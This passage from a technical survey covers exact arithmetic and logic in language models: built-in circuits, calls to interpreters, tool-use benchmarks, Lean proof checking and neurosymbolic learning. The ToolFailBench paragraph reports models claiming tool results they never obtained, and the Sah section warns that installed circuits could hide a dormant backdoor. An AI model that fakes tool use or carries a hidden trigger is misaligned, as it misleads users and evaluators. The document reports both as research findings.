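| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

The gain depends on how good the learned part already was, as the break-even condition predicts. The gain was 4 percentage points for addition and 77 for multiplication.

The calculator divides as exactly as it multiplies, so it doesn't explain why results were slightly worse for division. Dietz and Klakow attribute the gap to BIG-bench choosing its numbers differently from how they generated their training data. If they are right, the input mapping made more mistakes on a slightly different mix of numbers, even though the numbers had no more digits than before, which would be a small out-of-distribution failure in the interface.

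Dietz and Klakow also tried a bypass, a learned connection from the input mapping to the output mapping that skips the calculator. Small changes can pass through the bypass, so the whole module can learn from the final answers. A module with only the bypass was no better than the fine-tuned baseline. With both the bypass and the calculator, accuracy varied a lot during training and ended up lower than with the calculator alone. They suspect that the bypass learns faster, picks up shortcuts that do not generalize, and then interferes with the calculator's results. This supports the concern that a network trained around an exact mechanism may not learn to rely on it.

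The module has a fixed maximum length, which was ten digits in these experiments. The limit can be higher, but it has to be set before training. Each training example also contained exactly one calculation, and Dietz and Klakow left word problems to future work.

Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024), in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries*, tried to avoid the need for labels. They attached a small simulated computer and a library of compiled programs to the last layer of Llama 3.2. One of the language model's internal vectors selects a program and its inputs. The computer runs every possible choice, not just the most probable one, and assigns each result the probability of the choice that produced it. For example, if the model gives the input 2 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1, multiplying by 4 gives 8 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1.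 A small change in the model's weights therefore changes the result slightly, so training can improve the interface between the model and the computer using only the final answers.

However, the result is exact only when the model is certain of its inputs. Saldyt and Kambhampati fine-tuned the system on simple algorithms, such as sorting a list and computing Fibonacci numbers. It worked best for algorithms that need few sequential steps and can run largely in parallel. In a long program, the training signal has to travel back through every step. Saldyt and Kambhampati also warn that even if the signal reaches every step, a model may not learn to use the programs correctly.

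### Teaching a mechanism instead of installing it

Vergara-Browne and Soto wanted the language model to carry out the algorithm itself. They used Tracr to compile three programs, which check brackets, count the letter x and add two numbers. They then trained GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, to imitate the compiled networks, a method known as distillation. The training had three goals:

- GPT-2 should give the right answers.
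- A linear map applied to its residual stream should reproduce the compiled network's residual stream, layer by layer.
- Its predictions on ordinary text should stay close to those of the original model.

To make GPT-2 depend on the copied variables, they also swapped everything else in the residual stream at the last matched layer with the corresponding content from other training examples.

After training, the compiled network is no longer needed. The system is a GPT-2 with different weights and no separate mechanism, interface or router. It is a learned component, although a hand-written program supplied some of its training targets.

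The baseline was a GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks. On inputs like those in training, both versions scored at least 95%. Vergara-Browne and Soto then tried nine kinds of unfamiliar input. In the bracket task, only the totals for each type of bracket matter, so "[(])" counts as balanced.

| Task | Unfamiliar inputs | Can the compiled program solve them? | Distilled | Fine-tuned |
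|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Last bracket missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets | Up to 3 times the training length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | A new type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting x's | Only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting x's | Up to 3 times the training length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting x's | z instead of y as the other letter | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
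| Addition | Carries through every column, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Distillation clearly helped with brackets, but for counting and addition it made little difference or made performance worse. The compiled program only handles numbers of up to three digits, so GPT-2's failure on four-digit sums is weak evidence about whether it learned the program. The same is true of the results on strings three times as long, which exceed the program's maximum input length.

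A fairer test uses inputs that the program can solve. The compiled network would get every sum like 299 + 1 right, while the distilled GPT-2 got fewer than half. Replacing y with z makes no difference to a program that counts x's, but it reduced GPT-2's accuracy from 99.2% to 4.6%. GPT-2 had learned to reproduce the program's variables on familiar inputs, but not to follow the program on unfamiliar ones. Vergara-Browne and Soto likewise think that the model stops representing these variables when inputs differ greatly from the training data.

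The good results on long bracket strings don't show that GPT-2 runs the program either, since the program can't process those strings. It seems more likely that the program's intermediate values helped GPT-2 learn a better rule of its own. Intermediate values also helped networks trained with ALTA learn a general rule for parity. In Tracr-Injection, they helped with one task out of three. Each experiment there used one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

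Distillation makes the model easier to inspect. The linear map converts GPT-2's internal vectors back into the program's variables, such as the number of opening brackets so far. On the bracket task, adding noise to the directions that encode the answer hurt accuracy more than adding noise to random directions, which suggests the model uses them. GPT-2 predicted ordinary text almost as well as before distillation. But someone who needs correct sums would still have to test the model on every kind of input it might receive, as with any learned component. An installed mechanism applies the same rule to every input, so only the parts around it need such tests.

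### Circuits in added width

Sah installed circuits in two recent language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. Each model's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions. Sah added 1,140 dimensions to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen, and wrote the circuits only into the added dimensions, where digits and arithmetic symbols have their own encoding. The original and added dimensions don't exchange information until the final step, when the circuit raises the score of the next token in the answer.

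The alternative was to free up some of the existing 2,560 dimensions. When Sah tried this with Granite, the model got 97.5% of sums right, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14 to over 1,700 because the pretrained model had been using all of its dimensions.

#### Coping with normalization

Normalization rescales the residual stream before every step, and the circuit has no access to the scaling factor. A stored 7 might therefore arrive as 0.14 at one token and as 35 at another. Sah stores a reference value of 1 next to the 7. Normalization scales both values by the same factor, so the circuit receives 0.14 and 0.02 at the first token and 35 and 5 at the second, and the ratio is 7 in both cases.

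A feed-forward layer has no operation for division, so it approximates the ratio with a row of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a fixed weight s, and s grows by a factor of about 1.73 from one unit to the next. If v is the value that the circuit reads and r is the reference, a unit contributes

(v / r) × t² / (1 + eᵗ), where t = s × r.

The second factor is close to zero when t is very small or very large, so only a few units in the middle of the row contribute significantly to the sum. If the rescaling makes r 1.73 times as large, each unit takes the t that its neighbour had before. Different units then contribute, but the sum stays the same, and multiplying it by a constant gives v / r. With a long enough row, the error is less than 0.001%, apart from rounding. A version with a single scale answered 8% of sums correctly in Granite and 20% in Qwen.

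The added dimensions also disturb the original model. Normalization divides by an average over all dimensions, and extra dimensions that are mostly empty lower that average. In Granite, this would make the original values about 20% too large. Sah multiplies them by a constant that cancels this effect. Without this correction, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 77% to 58% in Granite and from 93% to 39% in Qwen.

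#### Reading the problem

The interface and the router are also hand-written circuits. They detect two whole numbers joined by a plus, minus or multiplication sign and followed by an equals sign. Granite's tokens contain one to three digits, so there are 51 ways to split a number of up to six digits, and the circuit handles them all. The only measurements Sah took from the models were the typical sizes of their residual streams, which determine the range the row of units has to cover. An estimate from the weights alone worked nearly as well.

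On 1,200 problems with numbers of one to six digits, every digit the circuit wrote was correct in 99.17% of cases for Granite and 100% for Qwen. The complete number in the text was correct in 97.08% and 99.50% of cases. Without the circuits, the models got 15.67% and 47.33% right.

Sah also fine-tuned both models on 12,800 examples, after which Granite scored 42.2% and Qwen 61.7%. This may be a weak baseline, since the unmodified Qwen scored 73.7% in the same comparison. The fine-tuned models also failed to continue a sentence properly after a mid-sentence calculation. The models with circuits continued it properly in 98% and 100% of cases.

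The circuits stayed off for all 11,134 prompts that should not have triggered them, including news articles, medical abstracts, computer code and near misses such as "12.5 + 3.4 =". With no failures in that many trials, the true failure rate for similar prompts is probably below 0.03%. The models also did about as well as before on 4,392 reasoning and general-knowledge questions. However, an earlier version of the Granite circuit wrongly turned on for all 50 test prompts that had a dollar sign before only the first number, and Sah had to add a rule for this case. Hand-written conditions can have gaps too, but people can fix the gaps they find without retraining the model.

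The router avoids unwanted answers partly by accepting few kinds of input. It ignores decimals, brackets, numbers with commas and calculations with more than two numbers. Each number can have at most six digits, numbers to be multiplied can have at most seven digits in total, and the circuit can't divide. For the 30-digit sum in the running example, the circuit does nothing and the language model answers on its own. Longer numbers need more layers and width. Sah estimates that a calculator for 18-digit numbers would need 44 layers, four more than Granite has.

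Each new model design also needs its own adjustments. In Google's Gemma 4, a circuit for logical formulas at first got fewer than half of its test cases right and responded to 30 of 60 unrelated prompts. It was in layers that reuse stored results from earlier layers, and those results overwrote its data. It got all 64 cases right after being moved to other layers and having its scaling corrected.

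The circuits add about 15 megabytes to Granite if the software stores and runs them separately from the original weights. But a short Python program outside the model solved all 1,200 problems. Sah recommends the circuits for settings that do not allow a model to run outside code. Sah warns that someone could use the same technique to hide a harmful circuit in a published model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the circuit if it does nothing until it receives a particular input.

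### Handing the result back

An exact result can make a language model less accurate if its format differs from the one the model normally uses. Sah's first circuit for Granite wrote every digit as a separate token, whereas Granite would write 1245 as "1" and "245". With this circuit, the number of correct answers on 60 school word problems fell from 41 to 22.

In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite now got wrong, the circuit's arithmetic was right, but the language model misinterpreted the result. After the circuit wrote 1245 as four single-digit tokens, the model continued with "1.2.4.5 / 15", as if the digits were a version number. In another problem it rejected the correct result of 5 × 250. Sah then gave the unmodified Granite the same text with separate digits, and it made the same mistakes in both cases. The errors therefore came from a mismatch between the separate digits and the patterns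 the network had learned, rather than from the added circuits. A similar mismatch can occur when a corrected circuit replaces a learned one. When a new version of the circuit grouped the digits in Granite's usual way, the model solved 42 of the 60 problems.

### Where the remaining errors occur

| System | How numbers reach the mechanism | What decides when it answers | What researchers train | Longest numbers |
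|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Through the text | Hand-written rules | Nothing in the modules | 40 digits in tests |
| Dietz and Klakow | Through a learned input mapping | Learned gates | Input and output mappings | 10 digits |
| Vergara-Browne and Soto | No separate mechanism | No router | All of GPT-2 | 3 digits in the compiled program |
| Sah | Through hand-written circuits | Hand-written circuits | Nothing | 6 digits |

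Sah traced all 14 errors in one set of 2,400 answers, half from each model, using the Granite version that wrote single digits. In eight cases, the circuit wrote the correct number and switched off, but the language model then added more digits. For example, the answer to 10 + −8 became 20 because the model put a 0 after the 2. This happened mostly with bare calculations, where nothing in the surrounding text indicated that the number was complete.

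Another five errors came from rounding. These models normally calculate in bfloat16, which can store numbers between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5. The circuit checks whether a column total has reached 70 by comparing it with 69.5, so a rounding error of half a unit can change a carry. In one case, −348 × 29 gave −9082 instead of −10092. All five answers were right when Sah used 32-bit numbers. Only the small added circuits need this precision, so the fix adds little computation.

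In the last case, the circuit failed to recognize a number at the start of the text and did nothing. None of the 14 errors came from the rules of arithmetic.

In two of the other installed mechanisms, errors also seem to come from the parts around the calculator. The Integrated Gated Calculator computes exactly, so its 1% to 2% of wrong answers must come from reading the problem or writing the result. In Neural Comprehension, the large drop in accuracy from bare calculations to word problems suggests that the language model often chose the wrong calculation. In Tracr-Injection, however, GPT-2 learned only an approximation of the program, so its errors on sums such as 299 + 1 come from the learned rule itself.

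Unwanted answers were rare in these tests, but missed problems were more common. Sah's models got 94% and 97% of 3,000 problems right when the formats were more varied. Some of the failures involved calculations such as "888+-25=", where the tokenizer merges the plus and minus signs into one token and the circuit doesn't detect the problem. A programmer can add a condition for each format, but people can phrase a calculation in more ways than anyone can list. A learned interface can cover more of them, though Dietz and Klakow's results for division suggest that even a modest change in the inputs can make it less accurate.

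## Language models that call external programs

Sah's built-in circuits correctly answered nearly all of 1,200 arithmetic problems, but a short Python program outside the model correctly answered all of them. An external program is also easier to use, because the language model writes a request as text, ordinary software carries it out, and nobody has to change the weights or write into the residual stream. The model no longer has to calculate, but it still has to write the right request and use the result properly.

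### How a call works

An earlier example described a train that left with 1,204 passengers and took on 387 more. A system with a calculator could find the total like this:

1. The software gives the model the question, a description of the calculator and the format for calling it.
2. The model writes a call, such as `1204 + 387`, one token at a time.
3. The software recognizes the format, pauses the model and passes the expression to the calculator.
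4. The calculator returns 1591, and the software adds this number to the text.
5. The model continues from the longer text, either with an answer or with another call.

The tool can be an interpreter instead of a calculator. An interpreter runs code in a language such as Python, so the model can write loops and whole algorithms. Python's whole numbers have no fixed maximum length, so the interpreter adds 30-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones.

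Only the calculation is exact. If the model writes `1204 - 387` when the problem requires a different expression, the calculator still returns 817, and nothing in the loop detects the mistake.

Developers can decide in advance when the system calls an external program. For example, the software could have the model write a program for every question and always use the program's output as the answer. The developer then knows that an interpreter did the arithmetic behind every answer, although the program itself may be wrong. Such a system is useless for questions that no program can answer.

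The alternative is to let the model choose when to call a tool. One system can then handle both invoices and poems, but because the model does the routing, developers can't be sure beforehand whether it will send a particular sum to the interpreter or predict the digits itself. The software's logs show which answers involved a call, so developers can recheck or reject the others.

### PAL and GSM-Hard

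In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested a system with fixed calls to a Python interpreter. They showed Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, a few word problems with Python programs that solve them. Codex then wrote a program for each new problem, and the interpreter ran it once to get the answer. In one of the examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under names such as `bagel_cost`, multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the product from 23.

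This problem comes from GSM8K, a set of school word problems in which about half the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. To test larger numbers, Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits. They got most of the 1,319 new answers from PAL's own programs. If a program had solved the original problem, they inserted the larger number and ran it again. For the remaining problems they sampled more programs, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand.

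| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Codex answers directly | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Codex reasons in writing | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Codex writes a program and an interpreter runs it | 72.0% | 61.2% |

When the problems used larger numbers, the interpreter's advantage over written reasoning grew from 6 percentage points to 38. The researchers compared the written reasoning for 25 problems in both versions and found it nearly identical in 16. Larger numbers therefore mainly caused arithmetic mistakes. An interpreter doesn't make those, so PAL's 11-point drop probably came from Codex writing worse programs when the numbers were large, or from errors in the new answers.

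GSM-Hard may slightly favour PAL. If a faulty program happened to give the right answer to an original problem, its output for the harder version became the official answer, and PAL could score a point by repeating the fault. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs and found no faults. Some of the new problems also make no sense. In one, a rink has 75 bumper cars, 9,318,738 of which are red, and the task is to find how many are yellow. A program that follows the instructions returns −46,593,607 without a warning.

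A control experiment separated the effect of the interpreter from the effect of writing code. Codex wrote the same kind of program but had to predict its output itself, and it solved only 23.2% of GSM8K, compared with 72.0% with the interpreter. It did worse than with written reasoning, probably because the code names each quantity without working out its value, which leaves all the arithmetic to the end.

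PAL's accuracy also depends on how well the model writes programs. With text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, written reasoning solved 26.5% of GSM8K and PAL solved 8.6%. With the later text-davinci-003, PAL solved 69.8% and written reasoning 65.3%. An exact mechanism can therefore make a system worse if the interface is poor, as the break-even condition predicts.

### What an interpreter adds to reasoning

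Newer models can call an interpreter several times while they work on a problem and read each result before they continue. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves two theorems about what this makes possible.

The first uses an idealized function that assigns each input a fixed random output. A tool can look up this output, but a model without the tool can only guess it. A guess at a 100-bit output is right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the model has almost no chance of finding some correct solutions without the tool.

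The second theorem concerns limits on the number of tokens a model can write. Checking ten million numbers in words takes at least ten million tokens, but a program with a loop needs only a few dozen. Under any such limit, a large enough problem of this kind can be solved only with the interpreter.

Neither theorem has much bearing on addition. The carry algorithm is predictable, so a model doesn't have to guess. The model also has to copy every digit into the call, so longer numbers need a longer call. The second theorem's argument applies better to multiplication. The schoolbook method needs 400 single-digit products for two 20-digit numbers and a million for two 1,000-digit numbers, while the call's length grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

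Both theorems are about what a model can produce, which may differ from what it usually produces, so Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They tested it on 512 very hard competition problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts was right. Compared with the original model without an interpreter, the trained model solved an additional 15.4% of the problems but failed on 1.8% that the original had solved.

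This is good evidence that the combined system can solve more problems, but weak evidence that it is more reliable, because a user who gets one answer gains little from a method that succeeds once in 256 attempts. The interpreter also may not explain the whole difference, since the original model hadn't received the extra training.

The gain was largest on problems that a standard algorithm can solve, but even on the most abstract problems the model with the interpreter was about 9 percentage points ahead. In one case the model guessed from a simple example that the answer was √3, tested the guess numerically on other examples and then looked for an algebraic proof. Unlike the adder in the running example, the code there helped the model find an argument that the code could not produce.

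*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the benefit varied across four types of problem and was smallest for geometry.

Lin and Xu's model didn't call the interpreter in 4 of 16 attempts at one difficult problem. After they changed the training to reward earlier calls, the model used code in all 16 attempts, and its average number of calls per problem in one set rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy stayed about the same, so calling a tool more often does not by itself improve the answers.

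### Long sums without a tool

Models have become much better at arithmetic since PAL, mainly by writing out long chains of reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested whether models got the first 15 significant digits of a result right. GPT-5 solved 76.6% of additions and 14.2% of multiplications with minimal reasoning, and maximal reasoning raised these scores to 98.4% and 97.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 42.2% of multiplications with maximal reasoning.

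*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports a harder test, run on October 31, 2026. The models had to add numbers of 10 to 1,000 digits and multiply numbers of 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. They could write at most 32,768 tokens per problem, including their reasoning. The table shows how many exact answers five of the models gave.

| Model | Sums, 10 to 100 digits (60 problems) | Sums, 300 digits (20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (20) | Products, up to 20 digits (120) |
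|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The strongest models can now add the 30-digit numbers of the running example with high accuracy without an external adder. The top three made no mistakes on 60 sums of up to 100 digits, so the true error rate of each on such sums is probably below 5%. An adder could therefore improve their accuracy by only a few percentage points.

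An exact tool could still help on longer sums, though Mohsenvand did not test these models with an interpreter. Python would add the numbers correctly, so any errors would have to come from the model, for instance if it miscopied one of the 2,000 digits in a call.

Software can detect most of the open models' failures, because those models ran out of tokens. The seven wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are harder to notice, because they were complete and looked like the correct ones, though they differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits. Length does not reliably indicate which answers to distrust, since GPT-6.1 Sol made two mistakes at 300 digits and one at 1,000.

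More tests can lower the estimated error rate, but they can't guarantee correct results as a written rule can. Mohsenvand proved that for any finite set of tests, some network that reads its own earlier steps passes every test but fails on a longer calculation. With stronger models, an exact tool adds much less accuracy on calculations of moderate length, but it still lets users know in advance that the arithmetic will be right.

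### Missing calls, wrong calls and misused results

A tool can't help if the model doesn't call it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) gave small open models a calculator and a search tool, and counted a call as necessary if the model could not do the task alone. Qwen3-4B failed to make 14.5% of necessary calls, Llama-3.1-8B 30.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B 39.0%.

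Some models write as if they had used a tool when they had not. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), two older small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, completed no tool calls on tasks that required them, though the test software may have failed to recognize some of mistral-7b's calls. Several of their answers still credited a tool by name and gave plausible values. Reading the answer does not catch this problem, so an evaluator has to check the log for a call.

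Models also call tools they don't need. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that in tests where none of the available tools was relevant to the question, top models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the error rate reached 37.5% among open models. Unneeded calls matter most when the model would have answered correctly by itself, as in the earlier example of a phone number that looks like a subtraction.

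A model can call an external program at the right time but send it the wrong calculation. Mohsenvand trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to send calculations to a separate arithmetic procedure during a conversation. The model made 80.9% of the calls it should have made before this training, when it had only four examples to follow, and 98.9% afterwards. The trained model wrote the right calculation for 98.3% of expressions in ordinary sentences, but for only 92.8% of word problems. The remaining 7% or so of word problems would get wrong answers even if the arithmetic was exact.

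The same training damaged other abilities. On 1,069 new problems from GSM8K, the trained model with the calculator solved 49.1%, while the original model without it solved 54.9%. On the 619 problems where the trained model used the calculator, it solved 327 and the original solved 368. It also did worse than the original on the problems it answered without the calculator. Mohsenvand concludes that the training, not the calculator, caused the decline by weakening the model's multi-step reasoning.

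Some faulty calls are easy to detect. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), models used wrong tool names or made calls that caused errors, and most models succeeded less often on tasks when they made these mistakes. A model can try again after an error message, but it gets no such message if it subtracts when it should have added.

In stronger models, a larger share of failures occurs after the call. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks with many real tools and diagnosed about 6,900 failures. Of these, 36.7% involved the tool calls, and the rest involved misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or drawing faulty conclusions from the results. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no call in 40.1% of its failed attempts. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped too early at rates of 3.6% and 3.8%, but drew faulty conclusions at rates of 19.8% and 25.0%.

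A tool's result can also conflict with the answer the model would have given alone. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted tool outputs on questions that models usually answered correctly without help. With a code interpreter, the "override rate" at one level of corruption ranged from 4.7% to 60.2% across 14 models. Developers therefore can't assume that different models will resolve such conflicts the same way.

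### Proof checkers

A proof checker is the strictest kind of external program. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, and its checker tests every step. A model can submit a proof, read the error messages and try again as often as necessary. If the statement stays fixed, a mistake in the proof wastes time but can't produce a false theorem, whereas a mistaken program in PAL still returns an answer.

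The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its authors intended. Lean could confirm that 1204 − 387 = 817, but this would not answer the question about the train. In advanced mathematics, checking whether a statement has the right meaning can take expert knowledge.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Performing any two in succession gives another in the collection, and each has an inverse. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

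The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Strict checking exposed problems that human readers had missed or left uncorrected, including many small errors in the published arguments and 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record that the project had to resolve.

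The 43-million-line proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, contains 2.05 million declarations, which include definitions and theorems, but most of them matter only inside the proof. A reader who trusts the checker needs to examine only the final statement and every definition it relies on. This is still hard, because the statement has to describe all the families and all 26 sporadic groups.

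The checker offers some protection against wrong definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof would exist. But a definition that is too broad makes the theorem easier to prove. In an extreme case, someone could define "sporadic" as "any finite simple group outside the 18 families". The theorem would then be true by definition, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

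For this reason, it matters that the statement describes the 26 sporadic groups individually. A participant in a discussion on the Lean community's Zulip chat recommended this because many results that depend on the classification check these groups one by one.

Mathematicians can also test definitions by proving familiar facts about what they define. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) defines eight of the families and 15 sporadic groups, and proves the size and simplicity of each group. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives a simple group of exactly that size is very unlikely to contain a mistake.

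A proof also depends on its axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote an early Lean statement of the classification theorem and added an axiom that makes any statement provable. The axiom was a convenient way to leave out proofs in a project about statements, but a finished proof that used it would be worthless. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so such an axiom is easy to detect.

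Another safeguard is to have different people write the statement and the proof. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, lists a July 2026 proof of the odd order theorem, an early step towards the classification of finite simple groups. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passed a check against a statement that the organizers of a public benchmark wrote independently. On that benchmark, described in lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, people review the statements and software checks the proofs.

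The risk is much smaller for a theorem with a short statement. The theorem in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) involves only positive whole numbers, addition and powers, although its proof runs to 13 million lines. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare some of the proof's intermediate results with the papers they came from. Some were narrower than the originals or used different definitions, but none of the differences was a mathematical error. The final theorem would hold even if every intermediate result differed from its source, because Lean checks the steps the proof uses.

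### Delay, security and questions without a program

Each call interrupts the model until the program returns a result. After the change in training in Lin and Xu's experiment, the model made more than 20 calls in a quarter of its attempts at the difficult problem. Written calculation can also be slow. On all twenty 1,000-digit sums, gpt-oss-120b used up its 32,768 tokens without finishing. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* found that reasoning with code was more concise than long written reasoning. A tool is therefore most likely to save time on long calculations. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that unnecessary calls waste computation and can reduce accuracy on simple tasks.

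Security depends on how much the tool can do. A calculator that accepts only arithmetic can at worst return an unhelpful number, but code in a general language such as Python can delete files, send private data over the internet or run forever. Developers therefore run such code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts access to files and networks and stops programs that take too long. The sandbox is another hand-specified mechanism that developers must maintain, and it may not block every harmful action.

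Many questions are only partly suitable for a program. One of the examples that Gao and colleagues showed Codex lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks for the number of vegetables. The program lists the vegetables with their quantities and adds them up to get 7. Codex solved 96.7% of such problems by writing programs, compared with 73.0% by written reasoning. The interpreter prevented counting mistakes, but Codex still had to know which objects to count.

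For other questions, such as whether a remark is sarcastic, nobody can write down the rule. Running a model's guess at the rule as code would not improve the answers.

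## Neural perception trained around a fixed logical program

A language model that writes a program to count vegetables must already have learned which objects are vegetables. Another design trains a network to recognize the objects and uses a fixed program to count them. The training data contain only the inputs and the final answers, so nobody has to label what the network should pass to the program. Researchers call these systems neurosymbolic, and they call the values the network passes to the program symbols or concepts. In the terms used so far, the network is a learned interface and the program is a hand-specified mechanism.

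### Adding two handwritten digits

DeepProbLog is a programming language for such systems. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, explain it with the task of adding two handwritten digits, given as images from the standard MNIST collection. Each training example is labelled only with the sum, not the individual digits, so an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 would have the label 8.

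The program is a single rule: if the first image shows N1, the second shows N2, and Z is N1 + N2, then the sum is Z. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network looks at each image separately and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9.
2. The program finds every pair of digits with the right sum, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair, and adds up the products. The total is the probability of the correct answer.
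3. The loss is the negative logarithm of that total, so it is small when the total is close to 1.
4. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each digit's probability would affect the total, and adjusts the network's weights accordingly.

Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, so the label is 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for 0 and 0.1 for 1, and the second image 0.2 for 0 and 0.6 for 1. Only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 give the right sum, so its probability is

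0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

If the network raised its probability that the second image is a 1 by 0.01, the total would rise by 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The same increase for a 0 would add only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probabilities for one image must add up to 1, so training pushes the network's prediction for the second image towards 1 and away from the other digits. In this way, a label for the sum provides a training signal for each digit. Sums of 0 and 18 are especially informative because each has only one possible reading (0 + 0 and 9 + 9), while a sum of 9 has ten.

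This works because DeepProbLog translates the rule into additions and multiplications, and errors can propagate back through these operations during training. Manhaeve and colleagues compared the system with an ordinary image network that predicts the sum directly.

| Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

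DeepProbLog's network only has to learn to recognize the ten digits, while the ordinary network also has to learn how to add them. With 300 examples, however, DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs.

### Scallop and other designs

The number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of images, so exact probabilities can take too long to compute. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a language of the same name that can keep only the k most probable ways of reaching an answer. With k = 1, it would keep only 0 + 1 in the example above and estimate the probability as 0.48 instead of 0.5. In exchange for this small error, the amount of computation no longer grows with every possible reading.

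Li and colleagues demonstrate Scallop on a simple version of Pac-Man. The player has to reach a flag on a 5 × 5 grid without touching a ghost, and the system sees only an image of the grid. A network classifies each cell as empty, player, flag or ghost. A short logic program then defines safe cells, links neighbouring ones, and finds a first move on a safe path to the flag. The only training signal is whether the player reached the flag. After 50 games, the system won 99.4% of its test games. A network that had to learn both perception and planning won 84.9% after 50,000 games.

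The path rule is recursive because if a safe path leads to a cell, one also leads to each of that cell's safe neighbours. Li and colleagues point out that the rule therefore works on grids of any size. However, the printed program contains the grid size, which a programmer would have to change for a larger grid.

Some related methods use the program only during training, after which the network answers alone. One of these, the Semantic Loss, penalizes a network when its symbols and answers contradict the rules. According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, such a network can still break the rules on new inputs, and even perfect compliance in training might not carry over to out-of-distribution inputs. DeepProbLog, by contrast, uses its program to compute every answer, so its answers always follow from the rules and the symbols the network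 supplies.

The program doesn't have to be differentiable. Abductive learning searches for symbols from which the program would produce the correct answer and that are as close as possible to the network's current guess. It then trains the network on those symbols as if they were labels.

### Longer numbers

A network that has learned digits from single-digit sums can also read longer numbers. *DeepProbLog* (2018) includes a program that reads a number one image at a time, multiplying the running total by ten before adding each new digit. Manhaeve and colleagues combined this program with the network they had trained on single-digit sums, and it got 93.4% of sums of two-digit numbers right without further training. A system trained on 15,000 sums of two-digit numbers scored 95.2%, and an ordinary network with the same training data scored 60.9%.

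They also tested the reverse arrangement, in which the input is digits instead of images and networks learn part of the algorithm. A hand-written program moved through the columns from right to left, and networks learned to output the digit to write and the carry for each column. After training on two-digit numbers, the system got every test sum of 64-digit numbers right. A column has only 200 possible inputs, so longer sums bring no new cases.

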